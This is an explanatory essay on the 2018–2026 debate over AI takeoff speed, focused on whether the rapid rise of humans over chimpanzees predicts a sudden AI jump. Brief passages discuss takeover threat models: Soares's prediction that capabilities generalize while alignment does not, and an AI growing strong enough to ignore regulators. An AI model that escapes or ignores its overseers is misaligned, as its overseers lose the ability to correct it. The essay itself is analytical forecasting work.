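# Why AI takeoff arguments moved away from the evolution of humans, 2018 to 2026

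## The argument from chimpanzees to humans

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being weaker than people at most cognitive work to being far stronger. The speed of a takeoff is how long that period lasts, and proposals have ranged from days to decades. Speed matters for planning because developers and governments could notice a problem and respond if the takeoff lasted several years, but mostly could not if it lasted several days.

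In the 2000s and early 2010s, AI programs were narrow and there was little to measure, so anyone estimating the speed of a takeoff had to reason from precedents. The most striking was the rise of humans. About seven million years ago, the ancestors of humans were apes with ape-sized brains and no special influence on the planet. Their descendants have language, science and nuclear weapons, and chimpanzees survive largely where humans let them. People who use the hominin analogy infer from this rapid rise over other apes how suddenly AI might surpass humans. (Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees; older writing on AI usually has "hominid".) From about 2018, forecasts based on computation, measured trends and models of automated AI research took the analogy's central place.

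The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky used the analogy to support his prediction of a sudden jump by a single AI, while Hanson expected faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky returned to the analogy in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He and Nate Soares still present it, almost step by step, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

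### The premises and the biology

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago.
2. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and differ little from them in known design.
3. Humans have enormously more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
4. So a small improvement to a mind can bring a very large gain in power.
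5. So AI, improving in small steps, may jump in the same way from below human ability to far above it.

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and this date is the best-established part of the argument. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so human evolution since the split took up roughly the last 1% of that time. Yudkowsky added in his 2008 posts that the two species share 95% of their DNA, but that figure depends on what one counts. In the complete genomes, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with that of another ape, though much of the mismatch lies in repetitive or fast-changing stretches that are hard to align. The percentage of shared DNA is also a poor guide to how differently two brains work.

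*Emerging brain organoids* describes the human brain as an enlarged primate brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is the usual figure. Yudkowsky's report puts it at "around four times". The fossil record also shows a roughly fourfold increase, over seven million years, but from a smaller starting size. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes, and *Homo sapiens* reached a mean of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age.

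Palaeontologists disagree about how steadily brain size increased. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* stresses long periods without change and treats them as evidence against a gradual trend within each species. But Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that most of the increase happened within single species and that it sped up in the later ones. Neither account describes a single jump from ape-sized to human-sized brains.

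The premise "little in known design" needs the most care, because it holds for the brain's parts but less well for its wiring. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports few qualitative differences in anatomy between humans and other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, have counterparts in other primates. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compares maps of the long-distance connections in human, chimpanzee and macaque brains. The patterns found only in humans are concentrated in regions of the temporal and parietal lobes linked to language and social understanding. This fits badly with the common view, which Yudkowsky's early posts lean towards, that the enlarged prefrontal cortex made the difference. It also means that a small change in the brain's parts could go with a fairly large change in what the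 brain does.

Nobody disputes that humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees, but that is a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short forum essay, points out that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards, although they are presumably cleverer, and that leopards sometimes kill them. There seems to be no general rule that smarter animals dominate others, and humans are a very large exception. The timing is also a problem for the argument, because people with roughly modern brains lived by foraging for more than nine tenths of the species' existence. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago.

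Yudkowsky's report makes a more limited argument from the fossil record that holds up better than the full analogy. He thinks most of the difference between the species lies in better algorithms (the brain's methods of processing information) and not in size, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly and humans would have evolved much sooner if enlargement were enough. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made further brain tissue more worth having, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. This counts against the view that each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially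 more resources. However, the argument does not establish a jump, and it measures success by offspring, which is very different from power over the world.

### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast progress, two meanings of "sudden" that people often confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend predicted. Progress that stays near its trend is continuous, however fast the trend is. AI Impacts expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. For instance, chess programs made a bit over five years' progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than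 ten years are rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five.

A dish of bacteria, an example that Yudkowsky and Soares also use, shows how fast continuous progress can be. Suppose a colony doubles every hour and fills its dish at hour 40. At hour 33 it covers only 1/128 of the dish, so more than 99% of the spreading happens in the last seven hours. Yet the growth rate never changes, and anyone who had counted the cells from the start could have predicted when the dish would fill. A takeoff could similarly be over in months without any discontinuity.

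The hominin analogy is mostly an argument that AI progress will be discontinuous. AI Impacts found it unconvincing but called the question open. One of its objections, which Paul Christiano also raised, was that natural selection was not optimizing for the things humans turned out to be good at.

### How developers train AI and measure its growth

The analogy compares natural selection with whatever process produces AI, which today is the training of neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by gradient descent. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, most of the training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next word,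 or piece of a word, in trillions of words of mostly human writing.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another forum essay, describes both evolution and gradient descent as local searches, which proceed by small changes to what they already have. If such a search suddenly produced much more intelligence, the essay argues, then small changes must have had large effects at that point, and the same might happen in AI training. The essay counts this as small but positive evidence for discontinuity, which seems about right, since nobody knows whether the two searches pass through similar designs. Their starting points certainly differ, because evolution had to produce language before anyone could write anything down, while a language model has human writing from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that, because AIs had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, those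 abilities are not guaranteed to act as thresholds for them.

Forecasters measure the amount of training in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each manage 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Numbers this large are usually compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, about three orders of magnitude in four years. By comparison, the hominin brain grew by about 0.6 of an order of magnitude in seven million years.

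Researchers improve AI by using more computation and by finding algorithms that get the same result with less. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training computation by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. For example, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute by that year's standard.

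A scaling law is an empirical relationship between a model's error and its size, data and training computation. In a simple form, the error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is computation and a is a small constant estimated from experiments. If a is 0.05, each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by about 0.89. Such curves are smooth over many orders of magnitude, and they gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate, which the fossil record had not. But they describe prediction error, which could fall steadily even if a model's abilities changed abruptly, so a smooth curve does not settle the question that the hominin analogy raised.

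### Three claims inside the argument

The inference from a small change in the brain to a large gain in power can rest on any of three claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

One explanation is that ability has a threshold, where a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in what a system can do. Yudkowsky's example, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. With k at 0.9994, the number of neutrons halves in about 1,155 generations and the reaction dies out. With k at 1.0006, the number doubles in about as many generations and keeps doubling. Perhaps minds have a similar threshold, and hominins crossed it.

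Yudkowsky was fairly cautious about this at the time. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he wrote that evolutionary history only "lightly suggests" such a threshold, "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He admitted that a few million years is long enough for much complex adaptation, so the human lead might be the sum of many changes. The missing gear also cannot be literally true, because natural selection does not build a nearly finished machine that lacks only its last part. He allowed that the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case AI development need not show a jump at the same point.

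Another claim is that intelligence has a simple core, meaning that one compact learning or reasoning algorithm accounts for most general ability. Human evolution seems to support this because it was quick and added no obvious new organ, which leaves little room for many separate inventions. AI Impacts treats this claim as a separate argument and notes that its implications depend on whether researchers have already found the algorithm. If they have not, finding it might cause a discontinuity. If they have, the remaining progress may come mostly from adding hardware and could well be continuous.

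A threshold does not require a simple core. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guesses that "a whole bag of design improvements" separated humans from chimpanzees. In his account, better modelling of other individuals led to better modelling of oneself, which helped language develop, which created politics and rewarded outwitting rivals. Selection pressure was constant, but each change made the next one easier to reach. If so, there was no single secret for evolution to find, and there may be none for AI researchers to find either.

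The remaining claim is that natural selection slowly built a brain that could learn from other brains, and that culture then produced most of the improvement, much faster. *Surprised by Brains* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, is a dialogue between two observers watching the first humans. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic replies that chimpanzees, which share 95% of human genes, should then do 95% as well. The Believer answers that ideas will accumulate rather than brains, and that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution is worth.

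If this account is right, the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees comes mainly from accumulated culture, and is much weaker evidence of how far one human mind exceeds one chimpanzee mind. That weakens the inference from human evolution to AI, as Yudkowsky recognized in his 2013 report. There are far more humans than chimpanzees and they communicate far better, so the gain may have come from starting to accumulate knowledge, which a species can do only once. He replied that humans may be 1% of the way past that threshold rather than 99%, because people cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another, whereas AIs could. But he also acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and he doubted that growth records alone could settle the question. On this account, for AI to repeat the human jump, it would need a way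 of improving that is faster than human research, just as culture was faster than genetic evolution. Yudkowsky's candidate was an AI that redesigns itself.

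## The objection that evolution was not selecting for technology

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an influential reply to the hominin analogy in his essay "Takeoff Speeds". He accepts that humans overtook chimpanzees abruptly, but argues that natural selection was not favouring the abilities in which humans pulled ahead, whereas AI developers will favour them from the start.

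To leave offspring, a chimpanzee has to find food, avoid predators and get along with other chimpanzees. These tasks have little to do with technology, science or building on the knowledge of earlier generations. The two sets of abilities overlap a little, or humans would never have evolved, but selection for one is only weak selection for the other. So there could have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology or culture, but that selection did not favor for millions of years. Natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that only distant descendants will receive. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups; someone who teaches a useful technique to the next generation, for example, gains little from doing so.

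At some point these abilities began to matter for survival, and selection quickly produced the improvements that had been available but unused. This looks like a leap on a graph of technological power, although reproductive fitness, which selection was acting on, may have risen smoothly throughout. Christiano thinks human technology behaves the same way, and that features nobody is working on change abruptly all the time.

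Christiano argues that AI developers will be working on usefulness all along. If a simple change would make AI much better at science, someone should make it early, while AI is still weak in other ways and the gain is modest. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff but still "a weak analogy". An AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have shaped it for useful work. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. In an interview, he said that a mind only as clever as a crow's, but built for science and engineering, could conceivably outdo humans at both.

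Christiano also used probability to bound how much the human case should change anyone's view. Suppose that, for the reasons above, evolution would have produced a human-style leap with probability p even if intelligence improves smoothly under direct effort. Then the leap is at most 1/p times as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy as it is if intelligence improves smoothly. If p is one half, the leap can at most double the odds of jumpiness, so a person who began at 20% should end no higher than about 33%. If p is 1%, the same person could end at 96%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how plausible the story about chimpanzees is.

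### What Christiano means by a slow takeoff

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At the 3% to 4% that he gave as the current rate in 2021, doubling takes around 20 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

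The test follows from his general case for gradual progress. A worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and a somewhat worse AGI should have almost as large an effect as a better one. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern. The hominin analogy challenges the claim about effects, because a somewhat worse AGI that was like a chimpanzee would have hardly any effect.

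World output is a poor way to check this, however. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part could grow steadily but stay too small to notice until late. In an extreme case, AI might produce 0.1% of world output and its part might grow a hundredfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. If output starts at 100, it is about 113 after one year and 1,106 after two. This counts as a fast takeoff even though both parts grow at constant rates. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly that economic growth is an overrated measure of AI progress. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold growth near its usual rate until an AI was strong enough to ignore regulators. His example was vaccines, which he said people could already design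 in a day, while approval took most of the remaining time.

So if the four-year doubling never comes, that would not by itself refute Christiano's point about selection.

### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought the argument had received far too little scrutiny for its influence. He split it into two claims in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He assigned a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

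Ngo grants that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills, but they lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a primitive language, though parrots can form words. Christiano's argument requires that chimpanzees lack these skills because selection did not directly favour them, and Ngo gives this explanation a 45% probability. Selection might not have favoured language because it is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners may be deceived or may take the information and give nothing back. But many forms of altruism face similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. Ngo still rates the explanation fairly highly because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

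He gives 40% to the idea that culture is not worth much until a species is already good at other things. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts for 1/(1−p) attempts on average, counting the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture could therefore become valuable quite suddenly for a species whose memory and social skills improve steadily. It may also be worth more in larger groups. He gives the last 15% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other abilities already in place. The way infants pick up language may be one such skill.

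Those two explanations together get 55%, and both count against Christiano's argument. If either is right, the abruptness came at least partly from how mental abilities depend on one another, and developers who wanted the equivalent of culture from the beginning might still see little return for years and then a great deal at once.

In a comment on the essay *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, objected that Ngo had made the argument sound like a claim that evolution was incompetent. Shah's version compares what evolution and human developers select for. He imagines studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for general relativity. He would learn the algebra much faster than a beginner, so a graph of his algebra ability would show a jump. It would be odd to call this an oversight in how he had learned algebra, because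 he had been learning physics. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, not early forms of culture, while humans will select for intelligence. On Shah's account, AI progress should be continuous even if developers are no better at optimization than evolution, provided they keep judging their systems by usefulness.

The same discussion shows that Ngo's first claim is ambiguous. One commenter thought a "no" supported Yudkowsky, since it would mean that human evolution had crossed a real threshold, and concluded that Ngo should therefore be about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Shah thought a "yes" supported Yudkowsky, since it would mean that small changes can bring large gains. Ngo then explained that he meant changes that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could bring about. He also asked whether monkeys bred over generations for progress towards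 a technological civilization would get there much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Shah said yes, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence. Ngo leaned slightly towards no.

Nobody can run that experiment, but Shah asked a smaller question that biologists might be able to answer. If one monkey has a mutation that gives it a little culture, does it have more offspring? If it does not, selection would not have favored the mutation, as Christiano supposes. If it usually does, that would count against his account, because selection should then have been improving culture in many species long before humans.

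### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then debated it at length in writing. Yudkowsky accepted part of the objection, agreeing that because selection had not aimed at general ability in either chimpanzees or humans, general ability should grow at least somewhat differently when people pursue it deliberately. He thought the difference was already visible in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could handle a wide range of text but which he considered less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee.

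His main reply is that the human case shows what is possible, whatever selection was favouring. Early humans evolved to chip hand-axes and outwit one another. With few further changes to the brain, their descendants could build a nuclear power station, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor had practised. So some fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to produce ability in many fields at once. AI researchers might come across something similar.

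This seems right, and Christiano's argument does not refute it. But it is a claim about which designs exist, and the dispute is about which systems come just before them. If developers already have narrower systems that do most of the world's valuable work, then finding the more general design could be a smaller step than it was for hominins. Yudkowsky thinks such intermediate systems are unlikely to matter much. He points out that no chimpanzee drives a car with only ten times the accident rate of a human driver. Christiano replies, as before, that evolution never selected chimpanzees for driving.

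Yudkowsky also complained that the essay argues from ignorance, because it distinguishes evolution from AI development and then assumes smooth progress by default, without deriving any particular curve for AI. He has a point, since discounting the chimpanzee case removes a reason to expect a jump but doesn't provide a reason to expect gradual progress. Christiano bases that expectation on the history of technology, where inventions usually start out poor and improve as more people work on them. He repeatedly asked for counterexamples other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aircraft, and Christiano replied that it needed a lot of improvement before it was important.

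### When evolution is a usable comparison

Later in 2021, Anson Ho collected the arguments on both sides and tried to say when evolution is a usable comparison. He borrowed a distinction from the researcher Steven Byrnes between a process that searches for designs and the mind that the search produces. Evolution and human researchers are both search processes, while a brain is a product. Ho added a third level, the product's effects on the world. Christiano's objection is about the search, while the speed of the human rise is about the effects, so a person can consistently accept that the searches differ and still think the effects could be alike. Ho was fairly confident of both claims, at four out of five on his own scale.

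Ho also asked when the selection pressures on human ancestors changed, and what evidence there is that they did. The slow growth of hominin brains suggests that, long before farming or science, selection was favouring something that large brains do. This gives Christiano only mixed support, because it fits his picture of continuous progress under selection followed by a leap in something else, but fits less well with the idea that selection for intelligence began late. Ho concluded that evolution could show which kinds of takeoff are plausible, but that using it as rigorous evidence would take far more knowledge than anyone had.

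### Whether developers would find the simple changes early

Even if Christiano is right about chimpanzees, his argument holds only if AI developers are selecting for the right thing and find the simple improvements early.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* doubts that AI researchers are selecting for the right thing. They have no direct measure of intelligence and have mostly used narrow substitutes, such as game scores. Ngo has a similar worry, which he calls capabilities misspecification. Developers may train an AI on whatever tasks are easiest to score and hope that the skills carry over to others, as happened when GPT-3 was trained to predict text. Its usefulness was then a by-product of its training, much as science was a by-product of selection for reproduction. Christiano had conceded that this often happens within a single training run. He denied that it happens to the field as a whole,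 presumably because developers can compare finished systems and fund the useful ones.

Evidence against this condition would be a new model that suddenly gained an ability of great practical value while the measures developers had been trying to improve stayed on trend. People can make such jumps less abrupt by working alongside an AI and covering for its weaknesses. Ngo notes that an animal has no such help and must be competent at everything it needs to do to survive.

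Ngo's best historical example of researchers failing to recognise an improvement early is neural networks, which mainstream AI research dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limits. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would help chimpanzees so much. Present-day developers have the example of humans to copy, but they understand little of how human intelligence works or of what happens inside their own networks.

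A missed idea could also grow more powerful the longer it went unnoticed. Suppose an AI's ability equals its computation multiplied by the quality of its methods, and a new idea raises that quality from 1 to 2. The idea adds 1 unit of ability if it is found when computation is 1, but 1,000 units if it is found after computation has grown to 1,000. If extra computation instead made up for the missing idea, growth in computation would make progress smoother. Ngo was very uncertain but guessed that AI had moved from computation making up for missing ideas towards computation multiplying their effect.

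Yudkowsky illustrates this worry with animal speed. In his example, an investor wants faster animals and can copy any successful species. For almost all of history, the investor would have studied falcons and ignored humans, who were slow runners but eventually built cars. A developer who pursues visible usefulness could overlook general intelligence in the same way, because small amounts of it are less useful than specialized tools. Christiano replied that some people are trying to build general AI, and that early versions should already help with research, including on AI.

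Christiano estimated that programs for playing Go had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant 16 years of progress at that rate in roughly five years. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he guessed that it was about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had done most of the work, and he expected no similar jump once an industry was investing heavily. He said that transformers, the network design behind modern language models, are barely visible as a jump on a graph of translation quality over time.

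Go therefore shows that many people have to be aiming at the right target, not just a few. Christiano said that a big application of AI would count against his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working, and that a more valuable application would count against it more. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI might well be a prototype of that kind, developed outside the main area of investment. They tried to turn the disagreement into bets and mostly failed, partly because Yudkowsky's view implies little about what happens before the jump.

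Two later arguments depend on whether a simple but important change remains to be made. Quintin Pope has argued that AI systems cannot repeat the human jump by acquiring culture, because they train on human culture from the start. Byrnes replies that there may be a more powerful learning algorithm still undiscovered.

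## Whether models trained on human culture have already had the human jump

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares turned the hominin analogy into a prediction about trained neural networks. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over very well to unfamiliar subjects. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He calls this point the sharp left turn. He also predicts that the AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will not carry over, but only the prediction about abilities concerns takeoff.

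Soares's evidence is again the rise of humans. Nobody bred people for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. On measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, a single new species far surpassed all earlier animals. The AI he has in mind has "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. It would not have to redesign itself, because humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He also argues, without relying on evolution, that many kinds of training reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so a capable enough system tends to become generally competent.

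Soares mentions the objection that humans succeeded through culture and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat that success, but he declines to argue about it. The objection is hard to avoid given his own measures, which include altitude and airspeed. Nobody flew until 1783, long after people had modern brains, so the bend in those measures came from accumulated engineering rather than a new kind of brain. He could fairly reply that the engineering needed the brain first, but that leaves the long delay unexplained.

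### Learning that disappeared at death

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, April 2023) is the fullest statement of the culture objection. It compares two learning processes that run at very different speeds. The essay later won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Natural selection changes the genes of a species slightly in each generation. Each animal also learns during its life, through a huge number of small changes to its brain. Almost all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, and its offspring start again with slightly different genes, a cycle that can continue for millions of years.

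Pope attributes the human jump to people starting to pass on some of their learning, which had previously been lost. Each generation gave the next better material to learn from, and knowledge accumulated. He thinks individual brains improved smoothly throughout, but that the improvement made little practical difference until people could build on what their parents knew.

AI developers could set up a similar situation, but it would be strange. They would train a great many slightly different networks from scratch for billions of steps each, delete them all, and use the results only to choose the next batch of designs. If one of those networks found a way to leave its knowledge to its successors, progress would suddenly speed up. In practice, developers use most of their computation to train a single large network, and a language model starts with the written record that human culture has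 accumulated. Pope concludes that developers have, in effect, already applied the sharp left turn to AI.

Pope checks whether some other large store of wasted learning might exist. Old models are the obvious candidate, since developers usually train each new one from scratch. He answers that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so there is little to recover. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If each uses three times as much, the figure is 50%. Recovering all of that would help but would not transform the rate of progress.

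The experiments that developers run before the main training are another candidate. OpenAI predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all its tuning work used as much computation as the final run. He also looks at model-agnostic meta-learning, a method that actually nests one learning process inside another. As first proposed, it used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

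### What a generation of selection is worth

Pope also estimates how much faster culture advances than genetic evolution. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.26 billion updates per person in each generation. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the lasting culture, about 126,000 updates remain for each one that natural selection makes. By this estimate, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

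This comparison treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope considers this cautious because a brain update is "probably better" at accumulating information, but he has no measurement to support that claim. Most brain updates record things of no lasting use, such as where someone left a spear, or repeat what all other children are learning. A generation of selection tests the genes of every member of the species against the demands of survival and reproduction.

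A brain that makes two updates a second makes 126,000 in about 17.5 hours. So the calculation favours culture only if one generation of selection across a whole species is worth less than 17.5 hours of one person's learning, which isn't obviously true. In Pope's favour, he counts only one brain, and a population of 10,000 people has 10,000 brains, although they mostly learn the same things.

The archaeological record is a better check. If culture changed 100,000 times faster than genes, one 20-year generation of cultural change would match two million years of natural selection. But *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 10,000 generations and spent more than nine tenths of them foraging, with tools that changed slowly. Perhaps the units are not comparable, or perhaps the share of learning that people passed on was far below one in 10,000 at first and rose later, as populations grew and people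 learned to write. The second explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the speed of the human takeoff depended on how quickly that share rose, which the calculation leaves out.

The two kinds of update also change different things, since natural selection changed the learner and brain updates changed what it knew. A chimpanzee's brain makes a vast number of updates too, yet chimpanzees have never acquired grammar from them. In AI, the nearest equivalents are a better training algorithm and more training with the existing one. Pope has good evidence that developers waste little training, but it doesn't show whether a much better algorithm remains to be found.

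None of this makes the human jump good evidence for an AI jump, because culture clearly did change much faster than genes. People went from the first farms to nuclear reactors in about 600 generations, while their brains changed little. That difference in speed is large enough for Pope's explanation, which doesn't depend on the figure of 100,000.

### Whether other animals wasted their learning

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that many other animals pass on more than their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and young beavers inherit dams. Kulveit argues that if so many species have found ways around the loss of learning at death, it would be surprising if a huge benefit from passing on learning had gone unused.

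Kulveit cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in some regions of the monkey cortex. He thinks this suggests that monkeys could copy a great deal from their parents if the benefits of copying more outweighed the drawbacks. But monkeys are rather poor imitators, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks.

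If animals already had the means to pass on learning, something else must have changed in humans. Kulveit suggests that culture became a second evolutionary process, which started once each idea or habit spread, on average, to more than one new person before dying out. That process led to the use of fire, symbols and trade. He offers this account tentatively, and mainly argues that nobody understands what happened well enough to choose between explanations. Humans have since evolved genetically for thousands of generations while living in cultures, so their present ability to absorb culture may be a result of the change rather than its cause.

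He illustrates the difference with an imaginary ape that can cast a spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits, gaining a 50% advantage in fitness. Its ancestors may have had enough memory to do this for a million years without benefiting, because none of them had found the string. Once an ape finds it, the change is sudden, and measuring the memory of apes would not have predicted it.

Pope replied that other animals already pass on as much learning as they can. As a made-up example, suppose each generation learns 100 units and can pass on at most 50. Every generation then starts with 50 and ends with 150. The inheritance gives each generation the same head start, but knowledge doesn't build up. Now suppose the limit disappears, and each generation adds 50 lasting units to whatever it received. After 100 generations the inheritance is 5,000 units. Only an inheritance that grows like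 this allows fast learning in brains to outpace genetic evolution.

This answers the point about beavers, and it has some support from archaeology. Early humans made Acheulean hand-axes to much the same designs for over a million years, as one would expect if their culture had reached a limit. But Pope does not explain what removed the limit, and says he was not trying to. He claims only that the jump required a large stock of wasted learning, whatever else it required.

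Kulveit thought this made the claim safer but less informative, because almost any unused resource could then count as the waste. He compared the human change to plugging modems into an old telephone line. The wire could always carry far more than a voice call used, and capacity jumped when people attached better equipment at each end. Symbolic language may have been a similar improvement, giving humans a much better code for their data as well as more data, and a better code can arrive suddenly.

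He also doubted that current AI wastes so little of what it learns. If a user explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new conversation, the model no longer has the idea, whereas a person would remember it. A model can also work out something useful for one user and keep none of it in its parameters, unless the developer later trains on the exchange. Nobody has measured how much useful learning is lost this way, but it is the closest thing in AI to the lost learning in Pope's account, so AI systems could still have a cultural transition of their own to come.

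### Why reasoning and culture appeared together

Pope's explanation depends on culture having produced the jump, rather than some new mental ability that came with it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, had raised a difficulty with this idea in 2021, in comments on a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Humans seem to have become general reasoners and started accumulating culture at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if the two abilities were separate.

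There is evidence that culture and individual reasoning are both important. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that raw intelligence does not explain human success. Stranded European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years. Making cassava safe to eat can take ten steps, which a person without the tradition would struggle to find by trial and error before the cyanide harmed them. But Tallinn pointed out that individual scientists and inventors have contributed far more than their share of progress, which suggests that individual reasoning matters a lot.

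Readers of Tallinn's comments offered two explanations for the coincidence. One cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that copying and reasoning are basically the same faculty, because anyone who copies a skill has to work out what the other person is trying to do. Another reader thought that each ability made the other more valuable, since better reasoners get more out of other people's information, and having more information makes reasoning more worthwhile. The coincidence may also be smaller than Tallinn supposed, because archaeologists have to infer both abilities from much the same tools and ornaments.

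Deutsch's idea would support Pope's position fairly well. If good copying requires general reasoning, then a network that learns to predict human writing should acquire some general reasoning along with the culture. The second idea supports his position less, because it attributes the human jump partly to a change in the brain that made people so good at adding to accumulated knowledge. Training on human writing would then supply that knowledge but not necessarily an equivalent change in the network.

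### Whether an explained case still counts as evidence

Pope concludes that if people understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, nobody should use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because its owners, "insane space clowns", have fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its safety record.

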